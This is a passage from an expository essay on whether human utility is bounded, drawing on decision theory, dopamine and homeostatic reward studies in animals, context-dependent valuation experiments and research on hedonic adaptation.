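Another reply is that a finite brain can follow a rule that covers infinitely many cases. Someone who prefers that fewer people be tortured can apply that preference to any two numbers of victims, even if both produce the same feeling of horror. They can compare even very long numbers digit by digit, without picturing the people.

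This shows that a limit on feelings doesn't limit how many outcomes a person can rank. But we can't infer from a ranking alone that utility is unbounded, since a bounded utility function can also decrease with every extra death.

Defenders of bounded utility also answer that people can't comprehend the numbers involved, some of which have too many digits to read in a lifetime. If we attached a machine to the brain to handle them, we would no longer be learning the preferences of an unmodified human. Nobody can extrapolate a person's utility to infinity from a few choices near zero.

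The last point is right, but it applies equally to a claimed ceiling. A human could read about only finitely many outcomes, so any utility function over them has a highest and lowest value. This makes utility trivially bounded, but it doesn't tell us whether the limit lies at a thousand deaths or a trillion, or whether the person would care less about the second trillion than the first.

The 16-bit proposal has a similar gap. Its defenders say a few bits are enough to choose between many deaths and fewer deaths, because the brain only needs to mark one option as bad and the other as less bad. But if the brain reuses the same few levels for each new pair of options, those levels are scores for one decision, and their limits don't imply a limit on the person's utility across all outcomes.

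### A choice between n deaths and 2n

Gambles can reveal more than rankings. Suppose someone must choose between:

- n deaths for certain;
- a 99.999% chance of 2n deaths and a 0.001% chance of none.

Many people would refuse the gamble, because it almost certainly doubles the deaths. Let D(n) be the disutility of n deaths, with D(0) = 0. Someone who maximises expected utility refuses the gamble when

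D(n) < 0.99999 × D(2n)

so D(2n) must be more than about 1.00001 times D(n). If the person would refuse at every n, this has to hold when n goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on. After k doublings, disutility is more than 1.00001^k times as large as D(1). This grows very slowly, taking about 69,000 doublings to reach 2, but it eventually passes any limit. Nobody with a bounded disutility function can therefore refuse at every n.

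The same test also rules out an unbounded function, in which the disutility of n deaths is the base-2 logarithm of 1 + n. Under this function, 2^k deaths have a disutility of about k, and twice as many have a disutility of about k + 1. The person refuses only while k is less than 0.99999 × (k + 1), which holds until k reaches about 99,999. Beyond that point, doubling the deaths adds too little disutility to outweigh the small chance that nobody dies.

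| Disutility of n deaths | Ceiling? | When the person starts to accept the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| n / (n + 1,000,000) | Yes | At about 50 billion deaths |
| log₂(1 + n) | No | At about 2^99,999 deaths, a number with 30,103 digits |
| √n | No | Never |

Accepting the gamble at one value of n would therefore show only that disutility grows very little between n and 2n. Accepting it at every n above some point wouldn't prove there is a ceiling either, since someone with logarithmic disutility would do the same. The person in the first row of the table would refuse the gamble for any number of deaths up to several times the Earth's population, so no experiment with realistic stakes could distinguish that person from someone with unbounded disutility.

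Refusals are also hard to interpret because people don't treat probabilities as the theory requires. Someone might ignore a chance of 0.001% and refuse at every n because n is less than 2n, whatever the shape of D. Other people give small probabilities too much weight, as Stauffer and colleagues note of human choices in general, and would accept too often. The monkey experiment avoided most of this problem by using only 50% chances for its main utility curves.

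Anyone who holds that human disutility is bounded must also accept that, for large enough n, people would or should take the gamble, which means a near-certainty of twice as many deaths in exchange for a tiny chance of none. Someone who is sure they would never do this has a reason to reject the bound, and evidence about dopamine levels doesn't rebut that reason.

### Bounded utility without neuroscience

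Some decision theorists want utility to be bounded for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain and go back to the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The chance of winning on toss k is 1/2^k and the prize is 2^k, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expected prize. The expected prize is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would give up everything they own to play.

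The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that people value extra money less as they get richer. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as 4 units for certain. But diminishing marginal utility doesn't solve the general problem. With any unbounded utility function, someone can redesign the game so that the prize on toss k has a *utility* of at least 2^k, which makes expected utility infinite again. A bounded function prevents this because no prize can have a utility above the bound.

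Infinite expected utility leads to strange behaviour. The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs consider someone who holds a ticket to a game like this, A, whose possible results are all finite but whose expected utility is infinite. After learning A's result, the person can pay $100 to swap it for a ticket to B, a fresh copy of the game. The person will pay whatever the result was, because it is finite and B's expected utility is infinite.

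The person can foresee that learning A's result means ending up with B minus $100. That is worse than keeping A, because A and B were equally good before the result was known, so the person would rather pay $50 not to learn it. Paying to avoid free and accurate information looks irrational, and someone with bounded utility never gets into this position.

This is a serious argument that a rational person's utility should be bounded, and it would apply equally to a creature with no dopamine. It doesn't show that people's utility is already bounded. People with unbounded utility would avoid the trap in practice as long as nobody offered them a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes. An AI that learned from someone's choices couldn't tell whether that person's utility was bounded, but an AI that planned for extreme possibilities would have to assume one or the other.

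### Thirst as distance from a set point

Satiation gives a more ordinary reason to believe in limits. A thirsty person values the first glass of water highly and may not want a seventh at all. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built this into the definition of reward. In their model, the body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature. The animal's drive, D, measures how far it is from all its set points together:

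D = (Σ |set point − current level|^n)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and n and m control the shape of the curve, with n > m > 1. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Prediction errors then train learned values on this reward in the usual way.

If n = 4, m = 2 and thirst is the only need, drive is the square of the water deficit. A person six glasses short has a drive of 36, and drinking one glass lowers it to 25, which gives a reward of 11.

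| Glass | Deficit before drinking | Reward | Reward with a taste bonus of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 8 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| 9 | −2 | −5 | −1 |

The person stops after six glasses because the seventh overshoots the set point. Someone who started ten glasses short would get 19 from the first glass instead of 11. If the person were also six units short of food, the first glass of water would be worth only about 7.1, because hunger would account for much of the total drive. Keramati and Gutkin use this effect to explain why hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

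The last column covers food and drink that people consume beyond their needs. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for tasty food that doesn't depend on need, and simulated animals then settle above their set point. In the example, the person drinks eight glasses instead of six. A term like this seems necessary because people eat dessert when they are full, but it also means that bodily need explains only part of a meal's value.

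If we use minus the drive as a person's utility, this model has a ceiling, because no state is better than having every quantity at its set point. But utility has no floor, since it keeps falling as a deficit grows: a deficit of 6 scores −36 and a deficit of 100 scores −10,000. In practice the person would die before reaching some deficits, but the formula doesn't give bounded utility.

Keramati and Gutkin are also too quick to treat their reward as equivalent to economic utility. In their model, a day when someone becomes very thirsty and then drinks yields a reward of 36 from the water, while a day without thirst yields none. Few people would prefer the thirsty day, and the model avoids ranking it higher only if we also count the harm of becoming thirsty.

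If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the losses and gains cancel, as prediction errors do when summed, and the total depends only on the starting and final states. An animal could then go through a dangerous deficit without reducing its total reward, provided it recovered by the end. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting later rewards removes this problem. The course of action with the highest discounted reward is then also the one that keeps the body closest to its set points, with earlier deviations counting for more.

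### Rats that suddenly want salt

Bodily state can change what an animal wants. Rats, for example, normally dislike very salty water but seek it out when their bodies lack sodium. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) asked whether rats have to learn to seek salt by tasting it while they need it.

They trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall just before a tube squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever appeared just before a squirt of sugar water, and a control lever was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

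After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, even though the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the other levers didn't increase, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more eager for everything. Several days after their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

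A simple TD learner can't do this, because it would have stored a negative value for the salt lever and would need new, pleasant experiences of salt to raise it. The rats seem to have stored *what* the lever predicted, a strong taste of salt, and worked out its value afresh from their current state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes this process with a factor, κ, that represents bodily state and adjusts learned value when the animal meets the cue. Robinson and Berridge use a version that adds the natural logarithm of κ to the learned reward. If the lever has a learned value of −2 and κ is 1, the value stays at −2 because log 1 is 0. If κ rises to about 148, log κ is 5 and the value rises to +3.

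Some evidence conflicts with this. In earlier experiments, rats that needed salt for the first time went back to actions that had once produced it only after tasting salt again in their new state. Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because their rats had a distinct cue to approach, whereas the earlier rats had to rely on memories of how rewarding an action had been. If they are right, an animal can want something through one route in the brain and not yet through another, and an observer who watched only lever-pressing for salt would have missed the change in what the rats wanted.

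The activity of dopamine neurons changes with the switch too. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded from six rats and found that salt normally pushed dopamine activity below its baseline. When the same rats lacked sodium, salt raised it more than sugar did. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't reduce the rats' appetite for salt, so the researchers concluded that the switch must arise elsewhere in the brain. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, found that as rats replenished their sodium, their dopamine response to salt dropped sharply just before they lost interest in it.

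Even for something as simple as sodium, though, an animal's appetite doesn't track exactly what its body needs. Rats that lack sodium like lithium chloride just as much as ordinary salt, probably because the two taste alike, even though lithium doesn't supply sodium. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, could reproduce this behavior with a homeostatic model only by having the simulated rats estimate from taste how much a drink would help restore their sodium to its set point.

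### Full of water and still wanting other things

Satiation is also specific to what the animal has consumed. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes an experiment in which a monkey drank glucose until it wanted no more. A neuron in its orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that represents reward value, gradually stopped responding to glucose. The neuron still responded to blackcurrant juice almost as strongly as before, and the monkey still wanted the juice.

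Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, found that being full of one thing can make another more attractive. After rats ate their fill of food, their dopamine response to food shrank and their response to sugar water grew. The usual pattern returned when the rats were tested hungry again. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, gave monkeys choices between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, whichever reward they were tiring of faster lost value relative to the other.

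Satiation for individual goods would limit total utility if a person cared about only a limited number of goods and none could ever contribute more than a fixed amount. With 20 goods and a maximum of 5 units each, for example, total utility could never exceed 100. The experiments support neither assumption, because they measured how much an animal wanted a few goods at one moment. A person who doesn't want another glass of water this evening will want one tomorrow, and would usually prefer a secure supply for forty years to one for twenty.

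People also care about outcomes that don't affect their own bodies. Someone who has just finished a large meal can still prefer that a food programme feeds two thousand children instead of one thousand. That preference may weaken as the numbers grow, and it may even have a ceiling, but the person's full stomach is not evidence of one.

These experiments show that preferences depend on bodily state. A person's utility function can still stay fixed if we describe outcomes more fully, so that "water while thirsty" and "water after six glasses" count as different outcomes. The rats' behaviour fits a single stable preference for sodium near its set point, which makes the same lever repulsive on one day and attractive on another. A model that scores "salt" or "water" without including the animal's state will mispredict the rats' behaviour on one of those days, whether or not its scores have a ceiling.

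## Rescaling to the rewards on offer, and whether it changes choices

Appetite changes how much an animal wants a reward. Even when appetite stays the same, the brain can rescale its response to a reward according to what else is on offer. If this rescaling affected choices, the value of an option would depend on the options around it. In experiments, some monkeys and people choose as if no rescaling had happened, while others choose a less rewarding option because it earlier looked good beside something worse.

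### Why a neuron should rescale

Suppose a neuron can fire between 0 and 50 times a second, and an animal may receive anything from 0 to 100 drops of juice. If the neuron spreads its firing evenly over that range, each extra drop adds half a spike a second. When the animal chooses between 1 drop and 2, random variation in the neuron's firing hides that small difference. If the neuron instead uses its whole firing range for the 0 to 2 drops now available, each drop adds 25 spikes a second and the difference is easy to detect.

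Range normalisation does this with the relative-value formula, (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest), applied to the rewards in the current situation. A second formula rescales the prediction error instead:

scaled error = (r − expected reward) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far rewards typically fall from their average.

Dividing errors by σ works like changing the learning rate, so learned values still settle at the average reward in drops. If a learner instead normalises the *reward* before comparing it with expectation, it stores a number between 0 and 1 and loses the actual amount.

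Suppose one cue leads to 0 or 0.05 ml of juice with equal chances, and another leads to 0 or 0.5 ml. An animal that scales its prediction errors still learns values of 0.025 and 0.25 for the two cues, so rescaled errors are not enough to make its values relative. If it instead normalises each cue's rewards by their range, both values settle at 0.5, and it has no reason to prefer the second cue.

### The same burst for ten times the juice

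In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz, 2005), one monkey saw pictures that predicted either 0 or 0.05 ml of liquid, 0 or 0.15 ml, or 0 or 0.5 ml, with both amounts in each pair equally likely. The larger amount exceeded the pair's average by 0.025, 0.075 and 0.25 ml, so the largest prediction error was ten times the smallest. Yet the 57 dopamine neurons recorded in this monkey responded about equally strongly to the larger amount in each pair. Another 53 neurons in a second monkey behaved the same way with pairs in which both amounts were above zero.

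The neurons could distinguish between amounts of juice. When juice arrived with no picture to predict it, 43 of 55 neurons responded more to 0.5 ml than to 0.05 ml. But the neurons' response to a given amount depended on what other amount was possible. In the second monkey, 0.15 ml raised firing when the other possible amount was 0.05 ml and lowered it when the other was 0.5 ml.

Dividing by the standard deviation explains the equal bursts. In an even gamble between 0 and m, the larger amount exceeds the average by m/2, and the standard deviation is also m/2, so the scaled error is always 1. Tobler and colleagues described dividing by the variance, the square of the standard deviation, but that would give scaled errors of 40 for the smallest prize and 4 for the largest. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, gives the standard deviation as the divisor. Dividing by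 the range fits just as well, because the range of such a gamble is always twice its standard deviation. Tobler and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not show which feature the neurons adapt to.

The same neurons had also responded two seconds earlier, when the picture appeared, and that response grew with the average amount the picture predicted. The first monkey also licked more in anticipation of larger amounts. So the difference between the pairs had not vanished from the dopamine signal or from the animal's expectations. This is the pattern that scaled errors produce, and range-normalised rewards would not produce it. (The rescaling can't account for the utility curve that Stauffer and colleagues found in dopamine responses, since their three gambles all had the same spread.)

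Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016) found similar evidence in people, reported in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*. Participants in a brain scanner predicted the size of each reward before seeing it. The rewards came from distributions with standard deviations of 5, 10 or 15. An error of 10 is unusual when the standard deviation is 5 and routine when it is 15, so a good learner should react to it more in the first case.

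Brain activity followed that rule. In the ventral striatum and the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, activity rose more steeply with the error when the standard deviation was small. The midbrain effect built up over the trials. The task was to state the average reward in its actual units, and participants whose brains rescaled more did this more accurately. The correlation between rescaling and inaccuracy was about −0.43 in the midbrain and −0.41 in the striatum. These correlations don't prove that rescaling caused the better predictions.

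### Two juices and an unchanged exchange rate

Rescaling looks more likely to distort choices when it occurs in the neurons that represent the options during a decision. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, studied these neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between two juices. Each "offer value" cell tracks the amount of one juice, and its firing rate rises roughly linearly with that amount. When the range of amounts doubles, the slope halves.

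Suppose juice A comes in amounts from 0 to 2 drops and juice B from 0 to 5, and the monkey picks the juice whose cells fire more. One drop of A is half of A's range, so it matches 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter raises the largest offer of B to 10 drops, one drop of A matches 5 drops of B. The experimenter could give the monkey any exchange rate by changing the largest offer.

To test this, Rustichini and colleagues halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through each session. Uncorrected rescaling should have changed the exchange rate by a factor of two. Over 220 sessions with two monkeys, the average ratio between the two rates was 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The neural recordings came from a separate experiment, so we can only infer that the cells rescaled in these sessions too, but several earlier studies had found this rescaling.

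The researchers conclude that a later stage of the decision circuit undoes the rescaling, perhaps by adjusting how strongly each group of cells drives the next. Rescaling a signal and then reversing it reduces the effect of noise that enters between the two steps. Similarly, a sound engineer who turns up the recording level for a quiet passage and turns the playback down by the same amount hears the passage at its true volume with less hiss. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, for cells with linear responses, using the full firing range gives the animal the highest expected payoff, because it makes the animal less likely to pick the juice it values less.

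This is the clearest case in which relative responses in neurons don't imply relative preferences. The cells rescaled their responses to the rewards on offer, but the monkeys' preferences between the juices stayed the same.

### A bend that moves over weeks

Bujold and colleagues changed the available rewards for weeks at a time and measured monkeys' attitudes to risk. Two monkeys faced choices with juice amounts of 0 to 0.5 ml, 0.5 to 1 ml and 0 to 1 ml in separate periods. A third monkey had a wide range of 0.1 to 1.3 ml and a low range of 0 to 0.5 ml. The researchers fitted a utility curve to the monkeys' choices in each period. Most curves had the S-shape that Stauffer and colleagues had found, which meant the monkeys sought risk below the bend and were cautious above it.

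If utility doesn't adapt, the curve for a narrow range of rewards should be a piece of the curve for the wide range. If it adapts fully, the whole S-shaped curve should shrink to fit the narrow range. Bujold and colleagues scored no adaptation as 0 and full adaptation as 1.

| Monkey | Low range | High range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.98 | not tested |

Monkey C, which adapted almost completely, had spent 54 weeks with the low range before the measurement. The other two had only weeks to adjust, and their curves were still shifted towards the amounts they had met earlier. With three animals, it's hard to separate the effect of time from individual differences. The method doesn't seem to create the result, since simulated choices from a monkey that never adapts scored only 0.01 and 0.10.

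These findings are compatible with the steady exchange rate between juices. Stretching a utility scale evenly changes no choices, as with Ana's utilities for Rome and Paris. But in these monkeys the bend in the utility curve moved, and that does change choices. If the bend sits in the middle of the range, a monkey will avoid small gambles around 0.4 ml when the range ends at 0.5 ml, because 0.4 is above the bend, and seek them when the range ends at 1 ml, because 0.4 is then below it. None of these findings suggests that a monkey would come to prefer less juice to more.

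### How 4 can beat 6

People who learn by trial and error sometimes come to prefer a smaller reward. Suppose someone learns about two pairs of symbols on a screen. The symbols in the first pair pay 2 and 4, and those in the second pay 6 and 10. Range normalisation within each pair gives the 4 a score of (4 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1 and the 6 a score of (6 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0. The better symbol in each pair still has the higher score, so the person chooses correctly while the pairs stay separate. But when the 4 and the 6 first appear together, the person picks the 4 because it has the higher score.

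This can happen even when rescaling is only partial. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) scores each outcome as a weighted mix of its place in the range of all outcomes (the overall score) and its place among the options on the current trial (the local score). In the example, outcomes run from 2 to 10, so the 4 has an overall score of 0.25 and the 6 has 0.5. If w is the weight on the local score, the 4 gets 0.25 + 0.75w and the 6 gets 0.5 − 0.5w.

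| Weight on the local score, w | Score of the 4 | Score of the 6 | Which one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | The 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.45 | The 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | The 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The 4 |

A weight of just over a fifth on the local score is enough to reverse this choice, but the threshold depends on the rewards. If the second pair paid 60 and 100, the 60 would win until the weight exceeded about a third.

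Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, produced a reversal of this kind with chances of reward instead of amounts. In their third experiment, 21 people learned about symbols shown in fixed pairs. In one pair, the symbols gave a reward 60% and 10% of the time, and in another, 80% and 70% of the time. When people first had to choose between the 60% and 80% symbols, they tended to choose the 60% one. Its chance of reward was 50 percentage points higher than that of the symbol it had been paired with, while the 80% symbol's was only 10 points higher.

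Two earlier experiments, with 30 and 24 people, help to rule out the possibility that people were simply confused by the new pairing. People preferred a symbol that had appeared beside a very poor option to one that paid off equally often but had appeared beside a fairly good option. In the first experiment, a model that learned relative values assigned an average probability of 62% to the choices people made when symbols from different pairs were first shown together. A model that learned absolute values assigned them 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

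Klein and colleagues also scanned the 24 people in the second experiment. Activity in the striatum rose when the chosen symbol gave a reward and fell when the unchosen one did, as expected of an error signal for relative values. They found no region with a signal that could train the absolute values of both options, though they note that brain scanning might miss a brief signal.

### How much people rescale

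Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, measured how much 60 people rescaled rewards when playing for real money. Some pairs of symbols offered €1 and others 10 cents. In each pair, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. The participants then chose between symbols from different pairs without seeing the results.

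The symbol with a 75% chance of 10 cents was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the one with a 25% chance of €1 was worth 25 cents. Yet people chose the first in 71% of the test choices that included it and the second in only 41%. They also chose the less valuable symbol more often when the two were paired.

In the model that fitted best, people learned from a mix of the real reward in euros and a rescaled reward that counted any win as 1. If the rescaled part has weight w, the learned value is 0.75 × [w + 0.1(1 − w)] for the 10-cent symbol and 0.25 for the €1 symbol. The 10-cent symbol therefore has the higher value when w is above about 0.26, and the average estimate of w was 0.5.

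Rescaling was much stronger when people got more feedback. Its weight was 0.34 in the experiment where people saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, and 0.58 in the one where they saw both outcomes on half the trials. Rescaling also grew during learning and was stronger in people who had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs. People seem to learn about each situation and judge outcomes within it, so rescaling isn't just a limit on what neurons can signal.

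People who rescaled more were better at finding the good symbol when only 10 cents was at stake, presumably because the small prize felt worth pursuing. But they did worse when choosing between symbols from different pairs. Differences in rescaling accounted for 19% of the variation between people in the first case and 42% in the second.

Researchers have also tested range normalisation against its main rival, divisive normalisation, which divides each reward by the sum of all the rewards on offer, so adding a third option lowers the scores of the other two. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, ran eight experiments with 500 people in total and found no such drop. In their first task, a symbol that gave about 50 points was more popular when it had been the best of a pair (14 and 50) than when it had been the middle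 of three (14, 50 and 86). That fits range normalisation, but people rated middle options even lower than the formula predicts, almost as low as the worst ones. Symbols that gave 86 points were also more popular than those that gave 50 and had been the best of their pair, which again suggests partial rescaling.

### When people know the odds

In the largest test, *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) compared choices learned from experience with choices made from written descriptions. They studied 561 people, about 50 per country. Participants first learned about symbols that paid 10 points or 1 point, with chances of 75% or 25%, and saw the outcomes of both options every time. They then chose between symbols from different pairs without feedback. Later they faced the same choices as lotteries, with the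 prizes and chances written out.

| Choice | Picked the option worth more on average, after learning | Picked it from a description |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 against 25% chance of 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 75% chance of 10 against 75% chance of 1 | 56% | 90% |
| 25% chance of 10 against 75% chance of 1 | 33% | 60% |

The last row shows the reversal that Anllo and colleagues were looking for. After learning, people chose the better option well under half the time (0.5 standard deviations below chance), but when the options were described to them, they chose it more than half the time (0.4 above). People in every country chose the better option less than half the time after learning, and the size of this effect didn't differ significantly between countries. Choices between described lotteries varied much more.

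The researchers found that a person's dislike of risk in the lotteries didn't account for how they chose after learning. Someone could still reasonably take the 75% chance of 1 point because they dislike risk, and some people took it even when shown the odds.

The middle row is even stronger evidence, because risk can't explain it. Both symbols won three times in four, but one gave ten times as many points. Nobody who wants points has a reason to choose the smaller prize, yet 44% of the choices after learning went to it. Poor memory could explain some of this, since guessing pushes results towards 50%, but it can't explain the 33% in the last row, which is well below that.

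Learning from experience is therefore one condition that brings out the bias. Another is that the options must appear in different combinations from those in which people learned about them. The bias weakens when people get new feedback. In the study by Klein and colleagues, people who had treated a 70% symbol and a 50% symbol as equally good began to favour the better one within several trials, though some biases lasted longer.

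### Rescaled value or a habit of choosing

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) suggest in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* that people may not rescale value at all. They propose that people learn ordinary values but also tend to repeat whatever they have often chosen. When one symbol pays off 60% of the time and its partner 10%, people can quickly settle on the first and keep choosing it. When the two pay off 80% and 70% of the time, people switch more. So when the 60% and 80% symbols are later paired, people have a stronger habit of choosing the 60% one.

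They ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier datasets with another 350, including data from Klein and colleagues and from both Bavard studies. A model with only reward learning and repetition explained the choices better than every normalisation model they tried. This model also requires less information, because people don't need to know the outcomes of options they didn't choose.

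The evidence against the habit explanation is mixed. Klein and colleagues found that how often people had chosen a symbol did not significantly predict their first choice in a new pairing, but their groups were small. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025), 30 people in the laboratory and 68 online reported the values of three options before choosing between them, and context had already distorted their reports. That seems to favour rescaled values over a mere habit of clicking, but Wagner and colleagues found that people also give higher valuations to options they have chosen more often.

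The near-tie between 10 points and 1 point in the 11-country study is harder to explain by repetition. People had picked the better symbol about 80% of the time in both kinds of pair, so they should have formed similar habits for the two symbols, and the larger prize should have decided the choice between them. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes a third possibility, that people get an internal reward for reaching the goal of picking the best option available, on top of the points.

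The three accounts disagree about which options will benefit, so the dispute matters for predicting choices. It matters less for learning what people want, because under all three a person can choose the symbol that pays 4 without wanting 4 more than 6.

### A preference or a mistake

One way to test whether a choice expresses a preference is to tell the person the facts and let them choose again. The lotteries in the 11-country study come close to this. The same people who had been nearly indifferent between the symbols for 10 points and 1 point chose the 10 points nine times out of ten once they could read what each option was worth. For money and points, then, the bias is mostly an error about what the options are worth. An AI that treated the learned choices as preferences would keep giving people the smaller prize, and they would object once they found out.

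The test is harder to apply when the reward is an experience. Klein and colleagues give the example of a diner who usually drinks a medium-quality wine alongside very poor ones, and who then orders it over a superior wine at a better restaurant. If the diner tries the superior wine and likes it more, the order was a mistake. But no payout table can show in advance which wine the diner will enjoy more, and having drunk the usual wine alongside poor ones could affect the enjoyment itself.

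The monkeys that Bujold and colleagues studied are the best candidates for having preferences that depend on the range of rewards. Lines on a screen showed them the amounts and probabilities before each choice, and they had learned to read these lines over more than 10,000 trials, so ignorance of the payoffs is unlikely to explain why their attitude to risk changed. A model of such a monkey would need to include the rewards it had encountered over the past weeks or months, but not a new exchange rate between juices every time the largest offer changed.

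## Hedonic adaptation and how far prediction errors explain it

Monkeys took weeks or months to adjust to a new range of juice rewards. People can take years to get used to a marriage, an injury or the loss of a job, and some never do. Psychologists call this adjustment hedonic adaptation. It resembles the way a prediction error shrinks as a learner comes to expect a reward. If the two were the same process, well-being would depend only on surprises, and nobody could make another person lastingly happier by improving their circumstances.

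### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people judge each experience against a level set by their past ones. Better circumstances raise that level, so the pleasure fades and people need something even better to feel it again. They called this the hedonic treadmill.

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman made the idea famous with a 1978 study that compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and the paralysed group rated their happiness above the midpoint of the scale. Many readers concluded that neither event has much effect on happiness in the long run.

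Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* why the data don't support that conclusion. The accident victims were much less happy than the controls, by about 0.75 standard deviations. The winners' result is weak evidence because a study with 22 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. The original researchers also questioned the winners and victims only after the event, so nobody knows how happy they had been before.

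*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) avoided most of these problems. It surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with matched players, so luck determined which of them got the money. The winners were still more satisfied with their lives, and the gain showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

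The evidence on income is similar. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, found that people's average happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same increase in happiness, and each extra dollar with a smaller one. For most people, they found no income at which happiness stopped rising, but among the least happy fifth or so, it levelled off at around $100,000 a year. These comparisons between people can't show how a raise changes one person's happiness, but they are hard to reconcile with complete adaptation to money.

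### Which events people get used to

The best evidence comes from panel studies, which question the same people year after year and so record how they felt before and after an event. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, by Lucas, Clark and colleagues, used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people. On average, life satisfaction changed when people married or lost a spouse and then moved back towards its earlier level. Individuals differed widely, however, and Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) also found groups that followed a very different course from the usual one after bereavement, divorce or marriage.

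*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found little evidence that German men adapt to unemployment, although people did adapt to most of the other events in the study, including being laid off. Unlike a layoff, which happens once, unemployment continues to affect someone every day.

Disability seems to have lasting effects too. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 people in one panel and 272 in another from before they became disabled until several years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the panel and the severity of the disability, and recovered little.

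| Event | Usual course of life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Marriage, birth of a child | Rises, then returns to its earlier level within a few years |
| Divorce | Recovers within a few years, though studies disagree on how fully |
| Death of a spouse | Falls sharply and takes about five to seven years to recover |
| Unemployment | Falls and recovers little while it lasts |
| Long-term disability | Falls and recovers little |

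The disagreement about divorce concerns the same meta-analysis, *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), which combined longitudinal studies of eight family and work events. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites it as evidence of sustained declines in well-being after divorce and the death of a spouse, while Luhmann and Intelisano's later review concludes that people on average adapt to both.

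Choosing a baseline is part of the difficulty. Suppose someone's satisfaction falls from 7 three years before a divorce to 6 in the last year of the marriage, and is 6.5 five years after the divorce. The person has more than recovered relative to the last year of the marriage, but is still half a point below where they were three years before the divorce.

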